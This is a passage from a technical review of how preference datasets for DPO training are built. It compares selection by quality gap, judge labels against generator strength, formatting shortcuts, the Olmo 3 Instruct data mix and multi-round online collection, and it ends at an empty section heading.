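Lee and colleagues also used the ratings to select pairs. They started with 16,500 pairs, each with a response from s1-32B as the preferred one and a response from s1-3B as the rejected one, and kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest rating gap on each of the five aspects.

Training on just 1,000 pairs raised the student's scores by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics tests and 2.3 on harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, the student scored as well as it did with the full dataset, and sometimes better. On the harder tests, it scored 60 percent with the full dataset and within 0.65 points of that with every set of 5,000. Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently. However, the sets overlapped heavily, with 87 percent of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence,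 which measures whether the overall plan makes sense.

This shows that most of the 16,500 pairs were unnecessary, but not that the selected pairs were useful because of their large gaps, because Lee and colleagues did not compare them with 5,000 pairs drawn at random. Their correctness experiment gives a reason to doubt that explanation, since its 3,500 problems added 1.9 points in mathematics without any selection for large gaps.

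Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, did include random subsets. They used a separate reward model to select 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference responses:

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
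| Gap near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model strongly disagrees with the label | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with large gaps worked better than pairs with near-zero gaps on all three datasets, and better than randomly selected pairs on two. On the dialogue data, random selection did slightly better, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the reward model being applied to unfamiliar preferences. A measured gap is only useful if the scores reflect the qualities the labels are supposed to reward.

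The best general method used two reward models to select pairs. Deng and colleagues briefly trained a small model with DPO to serve as the second, then dropped any pair if either model gave its two responses similar scores. This method scored 83.3 on summaries, 90.3 on dialogue and 91.7 on UltraFeedback.

### Gaps in following instructions

A test of instruction-following measured the gap by counting requirements. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on conversations with several constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone. They built three sets of 5,000 pairs with different gaps and tested the results on two benchmarks of multi-turn conversations:

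| Gap in constraints | SysBench, constraints met | SysBench, responses meeting all constraints | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 59.4 |

A gap of one constraint gave the worst results throughout. Widening the gap from two constraints to three or more made almost no difference on SysBench but helped on Multi-IF, so the benefit may level off here too.

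Huang and colleagues suggest that the judge's mistakes are less likely to make a label wrong when the gap between the two responses is wide. GPT-4o-mini checked each constraint, so one mistake can create an apparent gap of one between two equally good responses, but a gap of three would take at least three mistakes. The same reasoning applies to numerical scores. Suppose a reward model's error in comparing two responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model would mislabel 31 percent of pairs with a true gap of 0.5 and 2 percent of pairs with a true gap of 2.

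The paper's main method widens the gap by changing the prompt. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. The chosen response meets A, B, C and D, and the rejected one meets D, E and F, so the gap is only 1. Training on this pair would also teach the model to ignore E and F. The method replaces E and F with their opposites, for example by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". The chosen response now meets all six constraints and the rejected one meets only D, so the gap is 5.

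With 5,000 pairs, this method met 83.5 percent of SysBench constraints, compared with 80.6 percent for ordinary DPO. The reversal widens the gap but also removes contradictory lessons, and the method uses a modified loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gap alone.

### The vanishing gradient

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for choosing pairs with small gaps, meaning those a DPO-trained model barely separates, because pairs the model already separates well produce little gradient.

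The weight $\sigma(-u)$ in the DPO gradient shrinks as the model's margin $u$ grows:

$$\sigma(-0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0}} = 0.50, \qquad \sigma(-4) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4}} \approx 0.018.$$

A pair with a margin of 0 has about 28 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 4. If a dataset contains many pairs with a margin of 4, the developer pays to process them but the model learns almost nothing from them.

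But the margin $u$ is different from the quality gap. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO's margin is zero for every pair before training, however large the quality gap. The argument applies to wide-gap pairs only if the model learns to separate them quickly.

Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell rapidly on pairs with large gaps and stayed high on pairs with gaps near zero. But it fell just as rapidly on pairs where the reward model scored the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, and training on those pairs made the model much worse, so how quickly a model learns a pair is a poor guide to whether the pair is useful.

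A high weight also doesn't guarantee a useful update. The weight multiplies the difference between two gradients, one for each response, and this difference can be small when the responses are similar. The contributions from tokens before the point where the responses diverge cancel out completely. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to transcribe documents, favors pairs with large gaps partly because the updates for two similar responses can be nearly the same, which can impair learning.

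A developer can also keep wide-gap pairs contributing to training for longer by lowering $\beta$. Suppose training has raised the chosen response's log-probability, relative to the reference, by 40 more than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 4 and the weight is 0.018. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin is 0.4 and the weight is 0.40. The gradient is also proportional to $\beta$, which is now ten times smaller, but the pair's contribution still more than doubles. When Deng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, 3,000 selected pairs gave results comparable to a dataset 20 times as large.

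### A wide gap that the model has not yet learned

The two positions are compatible if the best pairs have a large quality gap but a small margin in the model being trained. Huang, Wu and colleagues turned this into a score:

$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big|.$$

The first term is the gap according to a reward model, and the second is the gap according to the model in training. Four invented pairs show how the score differs from DPO's weight:

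| Pair | Reward model's gap | Model's margin | $M_{AP}$ | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, not yet learned | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Clear difference, already learned | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Slight difference, not yet learned | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slight difference, exaggerated by the model | 0.5 | 4 | −3.5 | 0.018 |

$M_{AP}$ singles out the first pair, whereas DPO's weight does not distinguish it from the third, and a filter based only on the reward model does not distinguish it from the second.

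The absolute values provide some protection against wrong labels. In one real pair, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the model in training scored the correct one higher by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the pair's score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the filter would select the mislabelled pair. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, the filter also skips pairs where the reward model is right and the model in training is badly wrong.

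Because DPO's margins all start at zero, Huang, Wu and colleagues used the length-normalised log-probabilities from SimPO for the second term. They kept the top 40 percent of pairs by $M_{AP}$, about 24,000, and trained mainly with SimPO. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40 percent raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by $M_{AP}$ also beat selecting by either term alone. The result depends on the relative scale of the two terms, which a developer has to tune.

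Results from Deng and colleagues appear to contradict this. Selecting pairs with a *large* margin according to a DPO-trained model worked well on two of their three datasets. But that model was separate and had been trained beforehand on 2,000 pairs, so its margin probably served as a second check on the label. In $M_{AP}$, the margin shows what the model in training already favours. This explanation is an inference, since neither paper compares the two uses directly.

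### Why some filters remove wide gaps

RIP, the prompt filter described earlier, removes prompts whose best and worst responses are far apart. Other pipelines favor a larger gap. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum gap between the two responses, and also requires that the chosen one meet a basic standard of correctness and the rejected one have definite flaws. LLM-jp-4 also sets a minimum gap, and the Olmo 3 developers added weak generators to widen the contrast.

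The source of the gap between responses could explain the disagreement. If one model answers a vague prompt like "ice water thing" many times, the responses may differ because the model interpreted it differently each time, and the student then learns which interpretation the reward model scored higher. If a strong and a weak model answer a clear question about ice, the gap is more likely to reflect knowledge or reasoning that the student can use on other prompts.

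Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee and colleagues sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and had Llama 3 8B answer each one several times. The worst responses to poor prompts scored lower than the worst responses to good ones, as the explanation predicts. But the best responses scored lower too, so a poor prompt does not necessarily produce a wider gap. Deng and colleagues associate low-quality prompts with small gaps in data written by the model being trained. This may be because a model answers a hopeless prompt equally badly every time.

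Comparing the experiments also shows that the number of generators cannot be the deciding factor:

| Experiment | Who wrote each pair | Prompts | Gap that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (RIP) | One model, best and worst of 64 | Unfiltered user requests | Small |
| Huang and colleagues ($M_{AP}$) | One model | UltraFeedback | Large |
| Huang and colleagues (constraints) | One model, from five responses | Explicit constraints | Large |
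| Geng and colleagues | Two models | Tülu 3 | Large, up to about 0.55 |

Large gaps helped in two experiments where a single model wrote both responses. RIP differs in using messy prompts and 64 responses per prompt, which makes the worst response an extreme case. The most likely explanation is that a wide gap suggests a bad prompt when the prompts are unreliable, but a trustworthy label when they are clear. This is an inference, because the experiments also differ in their reward models, student models and tests.

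Geng and colleagues widened the gap by replacing the generators and kept the same prompts, whereas RIP narrows the average gap by discarding prompts, so the model trains on a different set. A developer could do both, first removing unclear prompts and then choosing generators that differ clearly in ability.

No experiment has isolated the source of the gap. A direct test would collect responses to clear and vague prompts, both from one model and from two models of different ability. It would then match the four sets for average gap and the quality of the chosen responses before training. If the explanation is right, wide gaps should help on the clear prompts whether the responses came from one model or two, and help much less on the vague ones. Until someone runs this test, a developer can read a sample of the pairs with the widest gaps and check whether the rejected responses answer the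 question badly or answer a different question.

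## Judge labels and model strength compared and combined

A builder who knows which of two generators is stronger can label every pair without a judge. A judge could still improve the dataset by reversing the label when the weaker model gave the better response, or by picking out the best and worst responses when several models have answered the same prompt. Experiments have found little benefit from reversing labels. Picking responses looks more useful, but its benefit is hard to separate from that of using more generators.

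### GPT-4o relabels a fixed pair

Geng and colleagues tested whether correcting the labels helps by having GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. GPT-4o scored the same responses using the Tülu 3 method. Its labels matched the original ones, which favored the larger model's response, on 80.5 percent of the pairs.

They then trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on each set of labels:

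| Benchmark | Before DPO | Labels from model size | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding false beliefs) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |

Changing almost a fifth of the labels made little difference to the average score. The model trained on GPT-4o labels did notably worse only on AlpacaEval 2, probably because of length bias. It wrote about 200 characters more per response, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects its scores for length.

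If GPT-4o had been right about all the disputed pairs, its labels would have removed a lot of noise, and the model should have improved. Many of those pairs were probably close calls, like most of the pairs on which Tao and Li's small labeller disagreed with people. GPT-4o may also have corrected some labels but made others wrong by favouring the longer response.

The test covers only part of what a judge can do. GPT-4o could swap the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, but it had no third response to choose from, so it could not replace the chosen response with a better one or the rejected response with a worse one.

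### How style can reveal the label

Another weakness of a fixed pair of generators is that the student can learn to order the pairs by a spurious feature. For example, if the stronger model often puts its final answer in bold and the weaker one rarely does, the student can use bold type as a shortcut. Curci and colleagues derived a formula for how well such a feature predicts the label.

Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected response has it. A guess based on the feature alone is right for the pairs in $a$, wrong for those in $b$, and right half the time for the rest:

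$$\text{accuracy} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

Now write $p_c$ and $p_r$ for how often the feature appears in chosen and rejected responses. Pairs in which both responses have it add equally to both rates, so $a - b = p_c - p_r$. If the feature is more common among rejected responses, the best guess is to pick the response without it, so only the size of the difference matters:

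$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If the stronger model uses bold in 90 percent of its responses and the weaker one in 30 percent, the accuracy of picking the chosen response by bold alone is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80 percent. If the two models write independently, only the chosen response has bold in 63 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.7) and only the rejected one in 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3). In the other 34 percent, both responses have bold or neither does, so a coin flip picks correctly in half of them, which adds 17 percent to the 63.

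The formula does not depend on dataset size, so collecting more pairs from the same two models does not weaken the shortcut. A check on the whole dataset can also miss it. Suppose the two models use bold in 90 and 30 percent of their responses to mathematics prompts, and in 30 and 90 percent of their responses to an equal number of coding prompts. Both use bold 60 percent of the time overall, so the check finds no difference, but a student that can tell mathematics from code can still guess 80 percent of the labels correctly.

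Using many generators weakens the shortcut if each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The formula then uses the average difference over all pairs. If the model that uses more bold wrote the chosen response in half the pairs and the rejected one in the rest, differences of +0.6 and −0.6 cancel, and bold no longer predicts which response was chosen. Using many generators works only if the feature is unrelated to quality and the judge ignores it. If stronger models generally use more bold, or the judge favors bold, the average stays above zero however many generators there are.

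The formula may also explain why relabelling a single pair achieves so little. If a judge reverses 19.5 percent of the labels without regard to bold type, the rates of 90 and 30 percent become 78 and 42 percent. Bold still predicts 68 percent of the labels, because the judge still usually prefers the same model's responses.

### Single pairs against judged data

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's response as chosen.

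They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was designed, on the original data and on each of five single-pair versions. Its average on four benchmarks was 38.75 before this training:

| Preference data | Change in average | Pairs with a longer chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
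| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 | – |

None of the single pairs worked nearly as well as the judged data. Length bias cannot be the only reason, because the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost none and still made the student worse.

Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than on the judged data. The difference ranged from 1.0 point for Aya-23-8B to 4.1 for Qwen1.5-7B. Mistral 7B was a partial exception, because it gained only 0.5 points from the judged data and 0.8 from the Gemma pair.

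Formatting could have provided a shortcut where length did not. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features in responses to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones by these features alone. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The classifier scored 83 percent for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias and 100 percent for another pair picked as an extreme case.

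This shows that a formatting shortcut was available, at least on mathematics prompts, but not that the students used it. The study reports no comparable score for the judged data, which may contain some of the same clues.

The training records offer indirect evidence. Students learned to order single-pair data about 27 percent more accurately than judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that students got better at the training objective without getting better at the tasks. However, pairs with a wide quality gap are also easy to order, so high accuracy alone does not prove that a student relied on formatting.

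### More generators without a judge

If a lack of variety is the problem, adding generators should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models from several families. Size doesn't reliably indicate strength across families, so they sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on instruction-following, mathematics and coding benchmarks. For each prompt, they drew two different tiers at random and one model from each, then labeled the higher-tier model's response as chosen.

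| Student | Average single pair | Best single pair | Nine generators | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine generators beat the average single pair for three of the four students, but the best single pair for only two. Using a variety of generators therefore seems useful mainly when the builder does not know which pair will work best.

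Most of the improvement was in following instructions. On IFEval, the nine generators gave each student about 70 percent of the gain from the judged data. That may reflect the choice of models as much as their variety, since IFEval was one of the benchmarks used to rank them.

The design also leaves much of the shortcut in place. Top-tier models wrote only chosen responses and bottom-tier models only rejected ones, while the middle tier wrote both. A habit shared by all three top-tier models and no others would appear in two thirds of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, and would predict 83 percent of the labels. When a judge labels the pairs, a strong model's poor response can be rejected, so the model's habits appear in both chosen and rejected responses.

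A judge also selects from several responses to each prompt, while the tier method draws only two. The remaining advantage of the judged data could come from either effect, or from differences between the generators. No experiment here covers all four combinations of generators and labels for one student:

| Generators and labels | Gain for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Gain for Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, labelled by strength | +6.2 | +0.6 |
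| One pair, labelled by a judge | +5.7 | Not tested |
| Many models, labelled by strength | Not tested | +1.5 |
| Many models, labelled by a judge | +5.8 | +3.2 |

The Tülu column comes from Geng and colleagues and the Qwen2 column from Curci and colleagues. The two groups used different benchmarks, so the gains are comparable only within a column. For Tülu, neither a judge nor more generators improved on the best single pair. For Qwen2, judged data from many generators gave by far the largest gain.

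### Why the two studies disagree

The closest comparison is between two OLMo 2 students. Geng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT model, and Curci and colleagues the 1-billion-parameter one. Both used prompts from OLMo 2 preference data and compared single pairs with judged data for the same model family. Four benchmarks appear in both studies, in slightly different versions:

| | OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT |
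|---|---|---|
| Single-pair generators | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
| Training updates | At least 3,100, with 32 pairs each | 1,000, with 128 pairs each |
| Average gain from judged data | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Average gain from single pairs | 6.1 | −0.1 |

The single pair gave the larger student most of the gain from judged data, but the smaller student gained nothing on average. The prompts probably do not explain this, since they came from similar collections.

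The choice of benchmarks does not explain it either. AlpacaEval 2, which only Geng and colleagues used, contributed a large part of the Tülu student's gain, but on the other ten benchmarks that student still averages 66.1 with either the single pair or the original Tülu 3 data.

The difference in starting models probably matters. Six of the seven students in the study by Curci and colleagues were finished chat models, which may have had less to gain. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used in the earlier experiment, was also a finished chat model, and training it to prefer its own responses to a smaller model's added only 0.4 points. But OLMo2-1B-SFT had been through only SFT, so prior chat training cannot explain its result.

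The generators may have been too strong for OLMo2-1B-SFT. It scored 51.9 on GSM8K, while two of the models that wrote rejected responses, OLMo 2 1B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, scored 67.5 and 79.5. Training against their responses could have taught the student to avoid mathematics that was better than its own. Only the three pairs that used these models for rejected responses lowered the student's average. This fits the warning from Geng and colleagues that training may do harm when both generators are much stronger than the student. In their test with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, however, one of the two Qwen 2.5 generators was stronger than the student on average and the other was weaker.

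However, the other students do not show this pattern. Qwen2 1.5B also scored well below OLMo 2 1B Instruct on GSM8K, at 53.4, yet its best single-pair result came from the pair of OLMo 2 32B and 1B.

The responses may also have contained different kinds of mistakes. Curci and colleagues discarded every response that reached the length limit, while Geng and colleagues' rejected responses probably included some in which a small model repeated itself until it reached the limit. Learning to avoid these obviously bad responses may have helped the student models in that study.

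Training settings are another possible cause. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data caused severe damage at learning rates that worked for the judged data, so they added lower rates to their search but kept the number of updates fixed. Geng and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found that a subset usually worked slightly better than the full dataset, which is consistent with the early stopping their theorem requires.

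Neither study trained a student on the other's pairs. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B would show whether the generators or the student caused the difference.

### When the stronger model teaches the wrong thing

A single pair can fail even when the student is stronger than both generators. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on strong-versus-weak pairs for reasoning and search. The reasoning pairs used school mathematics problems, and the search pairs used questions that require the model to look up several facts with a search engine.

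Seven pairs of generators improved the student's average. But an eighth pair, the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of a search model called ZeroSearch, lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. This score measures how many words the student's answer shares with the correct one.

ZeroSearch models learn to search with a simulated search engine, a language model that invents results and makes them progressively harder to use. Sun and colleagues suspect that the larger and smaller models trained with different simulators and so faced tasks of different difficulty. That may have taught them different skills, in which case the larger model's responses would not be better versions of the smaller one's. The study did not test this explanation. Pairs from SSRL, which also trains models without outside search results, failed in a similar way.

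It did check the labels of the seven successful pairs against known answers. In about a fifth of cases, exactly one of the two responses was correct, and the check could show whether the larger model had written it:

| Generators | Task | Change in student's average | Correct labels when one answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | Reasoning | +4.7 | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Reasoning | +2.2 | 66.8% |
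| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Reasoning | +0.8 | 66.7% |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | Search | +3.0 | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Search | +2.2 | 89.0% |
| AceSearcher 7B over 3B | Search | +1.2 | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Search | +0.2 | 89.1% |

For reasoning, a third of the labels that could be checked were wrong, so an answer checker or a good judge would have many to correct. But label accuracy does not explain why some model pairs worked better than others. The three reasoning pairs had almost identical label accuracy but very different gains, and the search pair with the most accurate labels helped least. In most response pairs, both answers were wrong, and the check could not show which response had the better reasoning or search strategy.

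Students also learned different habits from different pairs. In a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions, the student trained on Search-R1 pairs adapted its searches 89 percent of the time and verified information 5 percent of the time. The student trained on Qwen3 pairs adapted its searches 15 percent of the time and verified information 76 percent of the time. Mixing the datasets worked less well than these differences might suggest. A student trained on all four search datasets scored 52.8, above the average for a single dataset (52.4) but below the best one (53.7). On reasoning, the mixture scored 74.9, below both the average and the best single dataset.

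Training on each dataset separately and then merging the results worked better than mixing the data. Sun and colleagues trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged student) per dataset, then merged the adapters. Their merging method reached 58.0 on search and 79.3 on reasoning, 4.3 and 2.1 points above the best single dataset. A plain average of the adapters also beat the best single dataset on search, at 56.9, but fell below it on reasoning. The mixed-data and merged search models used the same pairs and almost the same number of training steps, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

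### Olmo 3 Instruct combines both sources

The Allen Institute for AI compared judged and strong-versus-weak pairs while developing Olmo 3 Instruct. The developers first tried to modernise their UltraFeedback-style pipeline by replacing the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and updating the generators. They trained an early 7-billion-parameter version on each dataset and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks, four of which appear here:

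| Preference data | Average | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak generators added | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
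| Strong-versus-weak pairs only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged and strong-versus-weak pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Data from the newer judge and generators did no better on average than the older data. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points, but lower scores on other benchmarks offset that gain. The developers suspect that the new generators were all so capable that the chosen and rejected responses were too similar.

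They therefore made the rejected responses worse by including some from weaker models in every set the judge scored, and by always using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Together, these changes added 2.0 points. The judge was more useful once it had poor responses to identify, which supports the idea that it helps mainly by selecting from a varied pool.

Strong-versus-weak pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, with reasoning switched off, gave an average score of 57.6, almost the same as the 57.4 from the improved judged data. The Qwen pairs were better for mathematics and coding competition problems, while the judged pairs did less damage to instruction-following. Training on both kept most of each advantage and gave the best average, 60.4.

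Much of that improvement comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the model trained on the combined data scored 66.9, at least 13 points higher than with either source alone. Without this benchmark, its lead over the strong-versus-weak pairs shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0, and its lead over the best judged data from 2.9 to 1.6. Such a large gain on one test might reflect something narrow, such as how the model formats its answers.

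The developers used both judge labels and model strength in the final dataset, which has about 260,000 prompts. For the 10,000 multi-turn conversations, they used model strength alone. GPT-4o or Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen version of the last turn, and GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The earlier turns were identical in both versions, so differences in their quality could not affect the label.

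Combining judge labels with model strength does not remove biases they share. Both favoured longer responses, so the developers still had to control length separately. In their talk on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert list another problem with the data: development models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

The comparison used one early checkpoint, and the ranking of the datasets might also change with a different starting model. Geng and Lambert warn that an SFT model that scores lower than another can score much higher than it after DPO. Differences between datasets as small as 0.1 or 0.2 points are not meaningful.

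The comparison also doesn't show that the judge's labels caused the improvement from combining the sources. The judged data included responses from many more models, which could have weakened any shortcut in the Qwen pairs. For example, if a formatting habit predicts 80 percent of the labels in the Qwen pairs but does no better than chance in an equal number of judged pairs, it predicts only 65 percent in the mixture. To separate the two effects, the developers could have used the same pool of generators as the judged data but labelled the responses by each model's benchmark scores instead of using a judge. If mixing those pairs with the Qwen data had also given about 60 points, the benefit would have come from the extra generators.

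## Collecting preferences over several rounds

A developer can build a whole preference dataset before training starts, or build it in stages, with the latest version of the model writing new responses each time. Working in stages means repeating a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current model write several responses to each prompt.
3. Have a judge or reward model score the responses, and form preference pairs from the scores.
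4. Train the model on these pairs, usually with DPO.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated model as the generator.

Each pass through the loop is a round. A developer who can afford 100,000 labelled pairs could use them in at least three ways:

| Schedule | Pairs per collection | Updates to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| One large collection | 100,000 | None |
| Four rounds | 25,000 | 3 |
| Labelling during every training step | 128 | About 780 |

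The number of labels is the same in each case, but the responses differ in age when the model trains on them. Labelling during every training step keeps the responses newest, but training then has to wait for the generator and the judge at every step. With rounds, the developer can generate and label thousands of responses in parallel.

Repeated collection began with human labels. According to its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches and used them to update its reward models and train successive versions of the chat model. Annotators compared responses from recent versions, partly because a reward model becomes less accurate on text unlike its training data. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds, collecting new human preferences and applying SFT and DPO in each.

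### What can change between rounds

A developer may draw new prompts for each round or reuse the old ones. They can keep the judge fixed or retrain it on recent responses. Training can continue from the latest model, or restart from the SFT model with the new pairs.

The choice of reference model affects how far the model can move. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $r$ for the reward implied by the judge's labels. The exact solution of the DPO objective after one round is $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$. If $\pi_1$ becomes the reference for the next round, and the judge stays the same, the next solution is $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp(r/\beta)$. After $k$ rounds, this gives

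$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Four rounds with an updated reference therefore have the same solution as one round with $\beta$ divided by four, which restrains the model much less. With a fixed reference, every round has the same solution, and new responses only help the model reach it more accurately. Real training stops before reaching the exact solution, but updating the reference still weakens the restraint.

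The case for collecting new rounds of preferences depends on three assumptions: old pairs show mistakes the model no longer makes, new samples show its current mistakes, and the judge can still distinguish between the new samples. Each holds in some experiments but not in others.

### Do old pairs stop being useful?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested labelling during every training step. The model in training was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models. It wrote two responses to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L compared them in both orders. The alternative was ordinary DPO on an existing dataset with human labels. Human raters then compared the two trained models:

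| Task | Online model won | Tie | Offline model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On summarization, the offline model's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising. This is consistent with the offline model no longer learning anything useful from a fixed dataset. But the offline data differed in more than the age of its responses, since it also had different labellers and responses from other models.

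Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of age more cleanly. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the generator received the latest weights. In the offline run, the starting model wrote every response. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to WildChat prompts. They trained separate models for mathematics and chat:

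| Generator updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |

The offline model improved much less, even though it had trained on responses from its own starting version. Responses can therefore become outdated even if they were on-policy at first. In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, so a developer can get the benefit of newer responses without constant labelling.

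These intervals are shorter than the rounds in most projects, though. One pass through the 1,000 chat prompts took about 32 steps, so an interval of 10 steps meant about three updates per pass. The experiment is weaker evidence about projects with three or four long rounds.

Sun and colleagues extended their comparison of UltraFeedback's responses with the model's own to two full rounds. The table shows how many points the second round added on AlpacaEval 2.0:

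| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Own responses | +12.8 | +12.5 |
| Own responses | UltraFeedback | +2.3 | +8.5 |
| Own responses | Own responses | +10.5 | About +5 |

Llama gained almost nothing from a second round of UltraFeedback pairs but a lot from new responses of its own. Zephyr, by contrast, had only been through SFT. After a round on its own responses, it gained more from UltraFeedback than from another round of its own. Existing pairs can still be useful if they contain something the model has not yet learned.

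### Do the model's own responses show what it gets wrong?

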